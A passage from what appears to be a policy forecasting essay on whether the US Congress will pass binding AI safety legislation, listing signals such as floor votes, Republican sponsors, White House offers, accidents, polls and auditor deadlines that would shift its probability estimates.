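News that a bill is gaining momentum should barely change the forecast. On 10 September 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Five days later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill. The same day, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) found that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. Neither effort had produced a law by early December.

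The following signs would be stronger evidence:

- **A recorded vote.** If either chamber passes a bill with binding rules on frontier developers before the August recess, the chance of step 2 or higher should rise to between 50 and 75 percent. A committee vote is worth much less, as the 2022 privacy bill showed.
- **Republican sponsors in the Senate.** Four Republicans who publicly support one text, about as many as Democrats will need, would matter more than a dozen who say they are worried.
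- **An offer from the White House.** If the administration names federal safety rules it would accept in return for overriding state laws, *b* should go up. A specific veto threat, or a bill that overrides the states and adds nothing, should lower the forecast.
- **The Senate's first choices.** Chris Van Hollen is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate's Democrats. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, describes his proposals for compulsory independent evaluation, liability for developers and a joint committee on AI. A new committee that can send bills to the floor would help. One that can only hold hearings might take the place of a law.
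- **An accident with named victims.** It should raise the forecast to about 70 percent if investigators trace the harm to a particular model within weeks, and if a pending bill would plausibly have prevented it. A further break-in with no injured public should change little.
- **The next Pew and Gallup surveys.** A fall of ten points or more in trust in AI companies would be the first good evidence of a collapse. Going by social media, that would do more for state laws and lawsuits than for a federal statute.
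- **The auditors.** If several of the six companies miss their 31 December deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, supporters of compulsory audits will have a simple argument. If all of them comply, opponents will say that no law is needed.
- **The use of existing powers.** Another export order against a single model would make step 5 more common in practice but could make Congress less likely to write it into law. A first European order to restrict or withdraw a model would show American legislators how such a power works.

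The forecast also falls as time passes without tightening. If 2027 ends with no tightening and no change in the inputs, the middle forecast drops from 42 to 24 percent because only one year remains.
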